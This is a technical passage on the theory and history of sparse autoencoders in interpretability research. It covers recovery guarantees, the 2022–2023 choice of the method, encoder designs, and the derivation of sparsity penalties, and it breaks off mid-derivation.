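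In Zhou and Klindt's model, the labels depend on the n variables only through n′ independent combinations. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the part of the activation vector that the classifier uses is linear in the variables at the global minimum, even if n is much larger than m. If the variables are also k-sparse and the combinations satisfy the spark condition, sparse recovery can find all n variables. With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths below 8, and both reached almost zero error at widths of 8 and above.

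This does not fit well with the usual account of superposition, in which a network overlaps its features because it has too few dimensions to keep them separate. In Zhou and Klindt's theorem, superposition stays linear because the labels depend on only a compressed version of the variables. A network that really has too few dimensions does better with a nonlinear representation. The negative result may not apply to sparse features, however, because its proof assumes that the variables fill a solid region of n-dimensional space. Vectors with at most k non-zero entries never do this when k is below n.

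### Which guarantees cover a trained sparse autoencoder

None of the classical guarantees covers a trained sparse autoencoder. The compressed sensing guarantees require the true W. A researcher could compute the coherence of the learned directions instead, but low coherence would show only that sparse values are unique given that dictionary, not that the dictionary is the network's. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires exact reconstruction, a firm limit on the number of active features and the right dictionary size. The standard training loss enforces neither exact reconstruction nor the limit, and the researcher has to guess the size. Spielman et al. and Arora et al. proved their results for their own algorithms, not for gradient descent on this loss.

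A second theorem by Peng and colleagues comes closer, because it allows approximate reconstruction and a dictionary that is too small. Such a dictionary recovers any feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that do not fit. If frequencies fall off as the inverse square of a feature's rank, a dictionary with 4,096 entries is guaranteed to recover only the most common features, numbering some constant times 64, though many more were recoverable in simulations. The theorem applies to any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that training a sparse autoencoder produces such a dictionary. More recent theorems address sparse autoencoders directly, but under their own models of the data.

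The number of active features may not be the main obstacle to recovery. Peng and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activation vectors of length 3,072, with 131,072 latents, 128 of them active at a time. If the latents' directions were random, the formula of Chandrasekaran and colleagues would allow recovery with over 200 active at a time.

The differences between random seeds are more troubling, because there would be none if the uniqueness theorems applied and training reached the best solution. *From superposition to sparse codes* suggests that the encoder and the optimisation fall short, which would not count against the theory. But the same differences would appear if the data lacked variety or if the network had no sparse linear features to find. Peng and colleagues' theorem also allows runs to agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

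Hillar and Sommer's theorem also gives no reason to choose an autoencoder over another dictionary learning method, since it applies to any procedure that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse values from a dictionary of the right size.

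## Picking the method: how sparse autoencoders were chosen, 2022 to 2023

Papers and forum posts that researchers wrote in 2022 and 2023 give most of their reasons for settling on sparse autoencoders, a choice that the recovery theorems do not explain.

### Three routes

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues named three ways to deal with superposition. The first is to train models that do not have it. The second is to take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete set of feature directions, one with more directions than dimensions. The third combines the two by training a model with less superposition so that what remains is easier to untangle.

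The first route, building a model without superposition, worked in the toy models. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss, because the network drops its less important features. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts a much larger rise in a language model, because a network gains more from overlapping its features when they are rarer, and language models represent very rare ones. For example, they store facts about some of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. The paper suggests mixture-of-experts models as a possible way around this, since they run only a few blocks of neurons on each token and can therefore have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

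The second route does not affect the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. The analyst stacks the activation vectors of d inputs into a d × m matrix H, then looks for a sparse d × n matrix A and an n × m matrix B whose product is close to H. The rows of B are the feature directions, and A holds the feature values. They foresaw four difficulties. The number of features, n, is unknown. For a large model, H could have millions of columns and billions of rows. The directions would not correspond to visible parts of the network, such as neurons. And since training would not discourage superposition, the analyst would have to untangle as much of it as the model contained. The proposal does not include an algorithm for solving the problem.

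### Why Anthropic gave up on sparse models

A year later, Bricken and colleagues reported that they had explored all three routes. They had expected the first, training a model without superposition, to work but to reduce performance. They would have accepted even a large drop in performance, because a model whose neurons each represented a single feature would have been so useful for research. They abandoned this route because neurons still represented multiple features after superposition was removed.

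Brian Chen, one of the team, trained models with activations so sparse that neurons typically fired alone. A layer with only one active neuron at a time has no superposition, but individual neurons in these models still responded to several unrelated features. A model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, shows why. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

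Suppose the neuron fires only on A. On a quarter of the inputs, the model predicts the token with certainty and has no loss. On the rest, it can only divide its probability evenly among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

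Both losses are lower than ln 4, about 1.39, which is the loss without any neuron. The reduction is exactly the amount of information in the neuron's on/off state, which is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. Cross-entropy therefore favours whatever mixture of features makes the neuron fire on half the inputs.

With squared error, by contrast, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 1/2 if the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If errors on one token carry more weight than errors on the others, dedicating the neuron to that token's feature gives the lowest loss. Bricken and colleagues rely on this difference when they train the sparse autoencoder, which minimises squared error and so should be under less pressure to mix features in its latents. This example has only one neuron and four features, so it does not guarantee that the latents in a real dictionary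 will be unmixed.

The counterexample also depends on neurons being scarce. With a neuron for every feature, the model could reach zero loss without mixing features. So the argument against sparse models is strong only if features greatly outnumber neurons, as superposition theory holds. But the counterexample also weakens the evidence for that theory, because it shows another way polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

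Other attempts on the first route went no better. In a comment on the toy models paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported a training method that made toy networks monosemantic, apparently without hurting performance in some limiting cases. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that performance was unharmed only because of the particular task used. Anthropic had also designed an activation function, SoLU, to align features with neurons. It seems to have made some neurons easier to interpret and others harder.

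Researchers have since returned to this route in another form. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The counterexample concerns sparse activations and does not directly apply to sparse weights. Gao and colleagues found small circuits that people could understand, but sparser weights made the models less capable. They had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and the models most people use are far larger.

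### A test on artificial data

An early test of the second route came in December 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They chose an autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty because it was among the simplest and most scalable sparse coding methods. They were not at all confident that it would work, because it might have found directions that reconstructed the data well but were not the ones that generated it. A couple of other researchers they spoke to had the same doubt.

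The artificial data had twice as many feature directions as dimensions, drawn at random from a sphere. Each activation vector was the sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a random non-negative strength. Some features were much more common than others and some tended to occur together, so the data were less tidy than those in the main toy model experiments.

To measure recovery they used the mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions of length one is their dot product. For n true directions g_j and learned directions d_i, the score is

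MMCS = (1/n) Σ_j max_i (g_j · d_i)

The maximum picks out the best match for each true feature, since even a perfect autoencoder can list the features in any order. A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match. But latents that match nothing don't lower the score, so a dictionary can reach 1 and still contain any number of spurious latents. Even a useless dictionary of 512 random directions in 64 dimensions would score about 0.37.

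The team trained many autoencoders with different L1 coefficients and dictionary sizes. With good settings, the learned directions matched the true ones almost completely. The best coefficients lay between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. Below that range, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well and still find the wrong directions. Recovery was less sensitive to dictionary size and stayed nearly complete with one to eight times as many latents as true features. Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger coefficients, but the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, which would produce some of this pattern by itself. Sharkey later called that division a mistake.

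Autoencoders trained to remove added noise also recovered the true features, so success did not depend on the L1 penalty. They usually scored very slightly lower, and the acceptable range of noise was narrower.

The team used artificial data to find signs that a dictionary had recovered the true features, which they could then look for in real activations, where the true features are unknown. Dead latents (latents that never fire) began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one had the right size, since only one of the many possible dictionaries is correct. As the penalty grew, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level over the good range and then rose sharply.

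The team then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model and got very different results. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the losses showed no obvious best setting, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. Conjecture listed many possible causes. The dictionaries might have been too small or the data too noisy. More seriously, a language model might have no consistent feature directions to find. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the cause was too little training. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features for a model with vectors of length 256, because many readers took it more seriously than he had intended.

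Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported further work from January and February 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. The artificial data now had 512 features, eight per dimension, whose frequencies followed a power law. The language model was now tiny, with vectors of length 16 between its layers. The plots for the two kinds of data looked much more alike than before, but the team had changed both the artificial data and the language model, so it is hard to say which change was responsible.

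The update also describes a random sample of 31 latents. One fires on Greek letters, another on the 9 in dates like 19xx, and another on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But the researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responds to both "Eqs" and parts of words about the brain.

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) replicated the result on artificial data and released code, since the original code was proprietary. Adam Shai and Trenton Bricken also replicated it. Bricken was the first to implement sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on the method while Anthropic was still treating it as one of several options.

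### Two papers on language models

The method became well known through two papers in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a layer of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues under Sharkey's supervision, focused mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

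| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 70 and 410 million parameters | a transformer with one layer |
| Activation vectors | mainly the residual stream, of length 512 or 1,024 | 512 neurons |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million vectors | 8 billion vectors |
| Expansion factor | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder weights | the same as the decoder's | separate from the decoder's |
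| Sparsity penalty | L1 | L1 |

Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability automatically. GPT-4 read texts that activated a latent and wrote a description of it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents' scores with those of the original axes, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

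The latents scored far better than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the last layer the improvement was minimal. Their absolute scores were not very high either. The researchers did not hand-pick the first five latents in one dictionary, which scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

A second test used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". The researchers replaced some latent values with those from a similar sentence about a different person. Changing the prediction to match the other sentence took fewer edits with latents than with PCA directions, which suggests that the latents isolate something the model uses.

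Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, which fits less well with the idea that the method was undoing superposition. A dictionary that small cannot contain more features than dimensions, so its high interpretability scores cannot be evidence that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The other finding is that reconstruction got worse smoothly as the researchers increased the sparsity penalty, with no bend in the curve. On Conjecture's artificial data, where a correct dictionary existed, the error had stayed level and then jumped. Cunningham and colleagues take the missing bend as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, though they say confirming this would require many more experiments. A smooth curve could also come from averaging over features of very different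 strengths and frequencies, each of which drops out at a different point.

The reconstructions also lost information that the model uses. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. On layers of neurons, the method often failed to produce an overcomplete dictionary because too many latents were dead.

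Bricken and colleagues had more success with neurons, in a much smaller model and with far more data. They looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and another 292 almost never fired. Jermyn, by then a co-author, scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. He considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Jermyn had a stake in the result, but the blinding reduced the risk of bias, and automated scoring also favoured the latents.

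When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from this dictionary, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They warn that such percentages may overstate how well the method works, because a long tail of rare features could account for the remainder.

They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, then trained a dictionary on its activations. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the neurons of the two transformers were matched the same way. The latents had some advantage, because each had about eight times as many candidates to match as each neuron had. Still, the result suggests that the latents are not just an accident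 of one training run. It does not show that they are the features of superposition theory, since the two networks learned from the same text and any regular structure in the text could appear in both.

To check how much of the structure came from the text alone, the team shuffled the trained transformer's weights and repeated the analysis. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, and the team could not make much sense of the others. Some structure therefore appears even in a network that has learned nothing, but training adds a great deal.

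### Why an autoencoder rather than classical dictionary learning

Bricken and colleagues tried several well-established algorithms for dictionary learning. They report significant problems with overfitting and give two reasons for preferring what they call a "weak dictionary learning algorithm".

One reason for choosing sparse autoencoders was that they scale better. Classical methods typically solve a new optimisation problem for every activation vector, while a sparse autoencoder computes its latent values with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Scale mattered to the team because the autoencoder's latents looked sharper and more interpretable with more training data.

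The other reason is that an iterative method might be "too strong" and recover features that the network cannot access. Unlike the argument from scale, this reason is based on how networks compute. But neither reason follows from the theory's three premises. The same theory would have been compatible with a different method if the network had been smaller or a classical algorithm had been faster.

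### The metric that failed

The team tried one principled measure of quality, total information, but it did not track sparsity or interpretability. It is based on the idea that the best decomposition gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the autoencoder's description of the activation vectors and whatever the autoencoder leaves out. If a few features generate each activation vector, naming those features should describe it efficiently.

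In practice, a run with hundreds of active latents per input could score better than a sparser run, because its lower reconstruction error more than made up for the longer list of latents. Perhaps the measure weighted the two parts badly, or perhaps the most compact description of these activations is not the sparse, readable one, which would be a more serious problem for the theory. Bricken and colleagues did not settle which was true. They relied on inspection and indirect measures instead, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Because the theory gave them no measure of success, they chose the method in large part by human judgement of interpretability, the same standard by which it later looked successful.

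### Sparse coding on networks before the toy models

Researchers were applying sparse coding to neural networks well before 2022, although in the usual history, superposition theory came first and sparse autoencoders followed. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to find linear structure in word embeddings. Subramanian and colleagues (2018) did the same with a sparse autoencoder.

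In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Their title describes embeddings as "a linear superposition of transformer factors". Yun's co-authors included Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding. According to Bricken and colleagues, though, Yun's team used an undercomplete dictionary, with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so they were not trying to find more features than dimensions.

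The theory has similar origins. Elhage and colleagues name Arora's work as the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. Arora's team suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings. Their work thus combined the idea and the technique several years before anyone trained the toy models.

The toy models did influence this research. Sharkey's team cites them as its motivation, and both 2023 papers present their dictionaries as a response to superposition. The toy models also gave researchers a reason to want more latents than dimensions, and showed how to test a method on data with known features. Sharkey estimates that his report advanced this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, which suggests he thinks others would soon have done similar work without it. That seems plausible, given how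 many of the method's components already existed.

The method also influenced the theory. After looking at their latents, Bricken and colleagues concluded that the toy models' picture of evenly spread directions was missing something crucial, because the directions of related latents cluster together.

The theory narrows the choice of method. Its premises imply that analysing a network after training requires a sparse and overcomplete decomposition, which rules out PCA and reading neurons one at a time. Several dictionary learning algorithms meet that description, and Anthropic chose among them largely by how well they scale.

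## Choosing the encoder

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder follows directly from the theory, but the encoder has to recover the feature values from the activation vector, which is harder. Compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas the standard encoder applies one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) followed by a ReLU.

Statisticians call this shortcut amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and then needs little computation for each new input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as motivating sparse coding, and a sparse autoencoder as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. A small example shows what the approximation loses.

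### Three directions at 120 degrees

The triangle from the toy models has directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), and each pair has a dot product of −1/2. The readout ReLU(Wᵀh) is exact when only one feature is active. If features 1 and 2 are both on at value 1, then x = (1, 1, 0) and h = w₁ + w₂ = (1/2, √3/2).

The dot products of h with the three directions are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout returns (1/2, 1/2, 0). It identifies the right features but halves their values, because each active feature subtracts 1/2 from the other's readout.

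If feature values can't be negative, L1 minimisation recovers the correct values, (1, 1, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so every solution of Wx = h has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). Since no entry can be negative, t is at least 0 and the L1 norm is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0.

Without the ban on negative values, t = −1 would be allowed and would give (0, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 1 instead of 2. L1 minimisation would then return feature 3 at −1 and miss both real features. A search for the sparsest solution would fail in the same way, since (0, 0, −1) has only one non-zero entry.

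Doubling the weights of the one-pass readout fixes this input, but the readout is then 2 for a feature that is on alone. No weights v and offset c make ReLU(v·h + c) equal to feature 1 on every input with one or two features on at value 1. The readout must be 1 when feature 1 is on alone and still be 1 when feature 2 is also on, so v·w₂ = 0. By the same reasoning, v·w₃ = 0. Since w₁ = −(w₂ + w₃), v·w₁ = 0 too. The readout is therefore the same whether feature 1 is on or off.

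One small hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. For non-negative inputs with at most two active features, feature 1 is exactly

ReLU(h₁ + |h₂|/√3)

where h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of h, and |h₂| = ReLU(h₂) + ReLU(−h₂). For h = (1/2, √3/2) this gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The other two features have the same formula in rotated coordinates. The formula applies one linear map when h₂ is positive and a different one when it is negative, which a single affine map cannot do.

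### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the sparse values an encoder returns and the best ones available. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the standard encoder always has this gap when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even if W satisfies the restricted isometry property, which would allow compressed sensing to recover the features.

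Their proof extends the triangle argument to any number of dimensions. When the encoder receives each of the n features alone, its outputs before the ReLU form an n × n table. Inputs with two active features force every off-diagonal entry to be zero, and the diagonal entries are positive, so the table has rank n. But the encoder computes these outputs from vectors with only m dimensions, which limits the rank to m.

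The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse input, so it does not show how large the gap is. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work proves that a similar encoder can identify the active features on most random inputs if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. For a rough estimate of the gap, suppose that 36 features with values near 1 are active in 768 dimensions and have random directions. The interference in each readout is then around √(36/768), or 0.2. A negative offset can remove most of the false signals this causes, but the values of the active features will still be wrong by about 0.2.

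To measure the gap, the researchers generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true feature values and the latents that matched them best.

- When they supplied the true feature values as training targets, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
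- When they supplied the true dictionary instead, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher. The best results came from taking the standard encoder's output and optimising it further for each input.
- When the methods had to learn both from 1,024 examples, sparse coding recovered the feature values over 10% better than the others. Sparse coding and the hidden-layer encoder also recovered the directions about 10% better than the standard sparse autoencoder.

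The result for the directions is the most serious for interpretability because it suggests that a weak encoder can make training produce a worse dictionary. Re-estimating the feature values afterwards would not fix the dictionary.

Sparse coding's lead may be partly an artefact of the data. The feature values came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. Sparse coding as the researchers define it can output negative values, but a ReLU encoder cannot. This does not affect the comparison between the standard and hidden-layer encoders, which end in the same nonlinearity. Sparse coding's lead also shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models.

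### Could a better encoder be too strong?

Better encoders exist, but they take more compute. Bricken and colleagues also worry that an iterative method might be "too strong", recovering features that the network itself cannot. They argue that the network cannot be finding the sparsest solution exactly, because that problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a feasible time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, has almost the same architecture as a transformer's layer of neurons, so it should be about as good as the network at recovering features.

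The first step is weaker than it seems because NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all dictionaries, and L1 minimisation finds the sparsest solution efficiently when the directions overlap little. The hardness result is therefore no reason to think that a network is limited to what one ReLU layer can recover.

What the network can access also depends on the computation after the layer under study. In a deep transformer, later layers apply many nonlinear steps to the residual stream, and the formula for the triangle needs only two. An encoder that matched the network's abilities could therefore have several layers. But in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the neurons' activations affect the output scores through linear maps, so an encoder no stronger than the rest of the network would have no ReLU.

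A weak encoder does not guarantee that the network uses the features it finds, either. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of input features from suitable random one-layer networks, even though nothing in such a network need depend on those ANDs. Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

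O'Neill and colleagues call the restriction to simple encoders "overly restrictive", because activations result from many rounds of computation. This reply alone is not convincing, because it addresses how the network produced its features, not the worry about which features later layers can read.

Their experiment on the language model GPT-2 Small is more informative. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on activation vectors of length 768. For 500 random latents from each dictionary, GPT-4o wrote an explanation, and a second copy of GPT-4o used it to predict which examples would activate the latent. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples that the second copy identified.

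| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One affine map and a ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer of 8,448 units | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring values below 0.00001 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The hidden-layer encoder used fewer active latents than the standard one, yet it reconstructed the activations better and its latents were much easier to explain. This is good evidence against the idea that more powerful encoders produce unreadable latents, though it comes from one layer of one model and the researchers cannot yet explain the difference. It doesn't settle the original worry, because a latent could be easy to explain and still describe something the network can't use. Shi and colleagues note that later proponents of the "too strong" argument also didn't test it empirically.

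The argument gives some support to cheap encoders in general. It does not single out one affine map and a ReLU.

### What an encoder assumes about geometry

The standard encoder applies an affine map and a ReLU, so each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that this encoder assumes a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else.

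This assumption can fail even when every feature is a direction. When one or two features are active in the triangle, feature 1 is among them whenever h points less than 120 degrees to either side of w₁. These directions form a wedge of 240 degrees, but a flat boundary cuts off only 180. A standard latent therefore can't always detect feature 1, let alone measure it. For example, when x = (1, 3, 0), the readout for feature 1 is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, which the ReLU turns into zero.

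Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption on clusters of points in a plane, treating each cluster as a concept. A flat boundary could separate clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. The best standard latents had an F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster and at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK encoders, which keep only the k largest values, have more flexible boundaries. However, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, they explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

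The team then designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. It measures the distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned points and converts the distances into non-negative values that sum to one, many of them exactly zero. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its best latents also matched parts of speech in a small transformer and object classes in an image model more closely than the other encoders' best latents did.

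These tests favour SpaDE, since its designers chose the properties of the artificial data. The concepts were also mutually exclusive, whereas superposition theory is about features that add together. Even so, Hindupur and colleagues are right to question whether the ReLU encoder follows from the linear representation hypothesis, because the encoder fails on the triangle even though the triangle satisfies that hypothesis exactly.

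### Tied and untied weights

A designer who keeps the standard encoder must also decide whether to tie its weights to the decoder's, so that it reads each latent along the same direction the decoder uses to write it. The toy models tie the weights, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues train the encoder and decoder weights separately.

Untied weights can cancel interference between features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that reads the first feature along its own direction also picks up 0.6 of the second, but one that reads along (1, −0.75) picks up all of the first and none of the second. This reading direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first feature's direction.

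Trained autoencoders seem to learn encoder weights that differ from their decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Their decoder directions were similar, but their encoder weights pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the three kinds. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between encoder and decoder weights in his replication. He argues that the two should differ because the encoder has to detect a feature amid interference, while the decoder has to represent it.

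How much the theory favours untied weights depends on how the directions are arranged. Shi and colleagues compare linear readouts for n evenly spread directions in m dimensions, with uncorrelated features of equal variance. The tied readout's error is n/m times that of the best untied one, but the best untied weights are the tied weights multiplied by m/n, so the reading directions do not change. Nanda's cosine similarity of 0.5 therefore fits better with directions that cluster, as Bricken and colleagues observed, than with the evenly spaced shapes of the toy models. However, the comparison leaves out the ReLU, and a low cosine similarity does not show that untied weights recover more true features.

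### Encoders that take several steps

Some recent sparse autoencoders bring back a little of the iteration that the standard encoder leaves out. Matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s, finds the direction with the largest dot product with the activation vector, subtracts the vector's component along that direction, and repeats on the remainder.

Suppose features 1 and 2 of the triangle both have value 1, and matching pursuit may only add positive amounts. It first assigns 1/2 to feature 1 (the two features tie, so starting with feature 1 is arbitrary), then 3/4 to feature 2. The next two steps add 3/8 to feature 1 and 3/16 to feature 2, for totals of 7/8 and 15/16. With further steps, both values converge to 1. If negative amounts are allowed, matching pursuit assigns −1 to feature 3 in the first step and stops, which is the same mistake L1 minimisation makes.

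*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds these steps into a sparse autoencoder called MP-SAE, partly to capture features that a linear readout would miss. An analyst can change the number of active latents after training by changing the number of steps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the design works well when features are highly correlated, the case where one-pass encoders should perform worst.

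The results on a larger language model are less encouraging. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an evaluation by Chanin on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass autoencoders, but they took much longer to train and did worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a known property of the text. Chanin advises against MP-SAEs as a first choice for practical interpretability. Better sparse inference may therefore not give an analyst more useful latents, possibly because real features do not fit the theory's premises well enough for it to help.

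The theory rules out a purely linear encoder, which cannot separate features that outnumber the dimensions, but it allows one-pass, hidden-layer and iterative encoders. If recovery were the only concern, the theory's premises would be a reason to use a hidden-layer or iterative encoder, since the standard one-pass encoder cannot be exact when overlapping features occur together. The main advantage of the standard encoder is that it needs little computation.

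## Choosing the sparsity penalty

The loss determines how many latents end up active. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ f_i. According to superposition theory, few features are active on any one input, so some pressure towards few active latents fits the theory. That pressure needn't come from an L1 penalty, and researchers have replaced L1 several times since 2024. The toy model's assumptions are specific enough for us to work out which penalty they imply and compare it with the ones in use.

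### What the toy model's assumptions imply

Elhage and colleagues specify how often features are active and how strong they are, but they do not derive a penalty from these assumptions. The calculation below does so with Bayes' rule. It is the usual treatment of a spike-and-slab prior, a distribution for quantities that are often exactly zero and otherwise spread over a range.

In the toy model, h is exactly Wx. Feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the others, and its strength when active is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A real activation vector also contains things the dictionary misses, so the calculation needs the extra assumption that h equals Wx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every dimension.

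Given h, the probability density of a list of feature values x is proportional to a product. One factor, exp(−‖h − Wx‖²/2σ²), measures how well x fits h. The others are p_i for every active feature and 1 − p_i for every inactive one. The strength of an active feature contributes nothing, because the uniform distribution has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Taking the negative logarithm, multiplying by 2σ² and dropping constants leaves

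‖h − Wx‖² + 2σ² Σ_{active i} log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

The most probable x is the one that minimises this expression. The sum adds a fixed amount for each active feature, however strong the feature is, so it is an L0 penalty. The amount is larger for rarer features. The logarithm is 4.6 for a feature that is active on one input in a hundred and 9.2 for one that is active on one input in ten thousand.

For example, take a single feature whose direction has length one and overlaps with no other active feature. Let σ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, and suppose the readout along the feature's direction is a. Leaving the feature out gives a squared error of a². Including it at strength a removes the error but adds a penalty of 2 × 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.092. The best explanation therefore includes the feature if a is above 0.30, and gives it the full strength a. For a feature with p = 0.0001, the threshold rises to 0.43,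 because including a rarer feature requires stronger evidence.

The exact threshold depends on what we mean by the best explanation. If we choose the most probable set of active features, averaging over their possible strengths, the threshold for p = 0.01 rises from 0.30 to 0.35, though the penalty per active feature is still fixed. To minimize the expected squared error in each feature value, we should average x over all explanations, weighted by their probability, and that average is almost never exactly zero. So even with all the toy model's assumptions, the answer is sparse only if we choose a single best explanation.

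The form of the penalty depends on how the strengths of active features are distributed. Elhage and colleagues call their uniform distribution "arbitrary" and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, each active feature adds a further 2σ²(x_i/μ + log μ), and the penalty becomes a mixture of L0 and L1. If they follow a power law, the extra term grows with the logarithm of the strength, much more slowly than L1 for strong features. The theory's three premises don't favour any of these distributions over the others.

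An L1 penalty alone corresponds to an exponential distribution without the spike at zero. Under that distribution, every feature is present to some degree on every input, which contradicts the premise that few features are active. It also fits the toy data badly. At p = 0.01, a feature's average value, including the inputs where it is absent, is 0.005. An exponential distribution with that mean and σ = 0.1 would give λ = 4. An L1 penalty that large would set every value below 2 to zero, but no feature in the toy model is stronger than 1. L1 is therefore hard to defend as a description of how features behave, and the best argument for it is the one from compressed sensing, that it is easier to optimise than L0 and can substitute for it.

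The calculation also assumes that W is known. An autoencoder has to learn the directions too, using the same loss, so a penalty that selects the right features given the right dictionary could still lead to a wrong dictionary during training.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The number of active latents is a poor training signal because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It stays constant when the weights change slightly and jumps when a latent switches on or off. The L1 penalty changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. But it also grows with the strength of each latent, which biases the activations toward zero.

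Suppose a latent's direction matches a feature of strength a, and nothing else is active. If the latent has value f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. Its derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero at

f = a − λ/2

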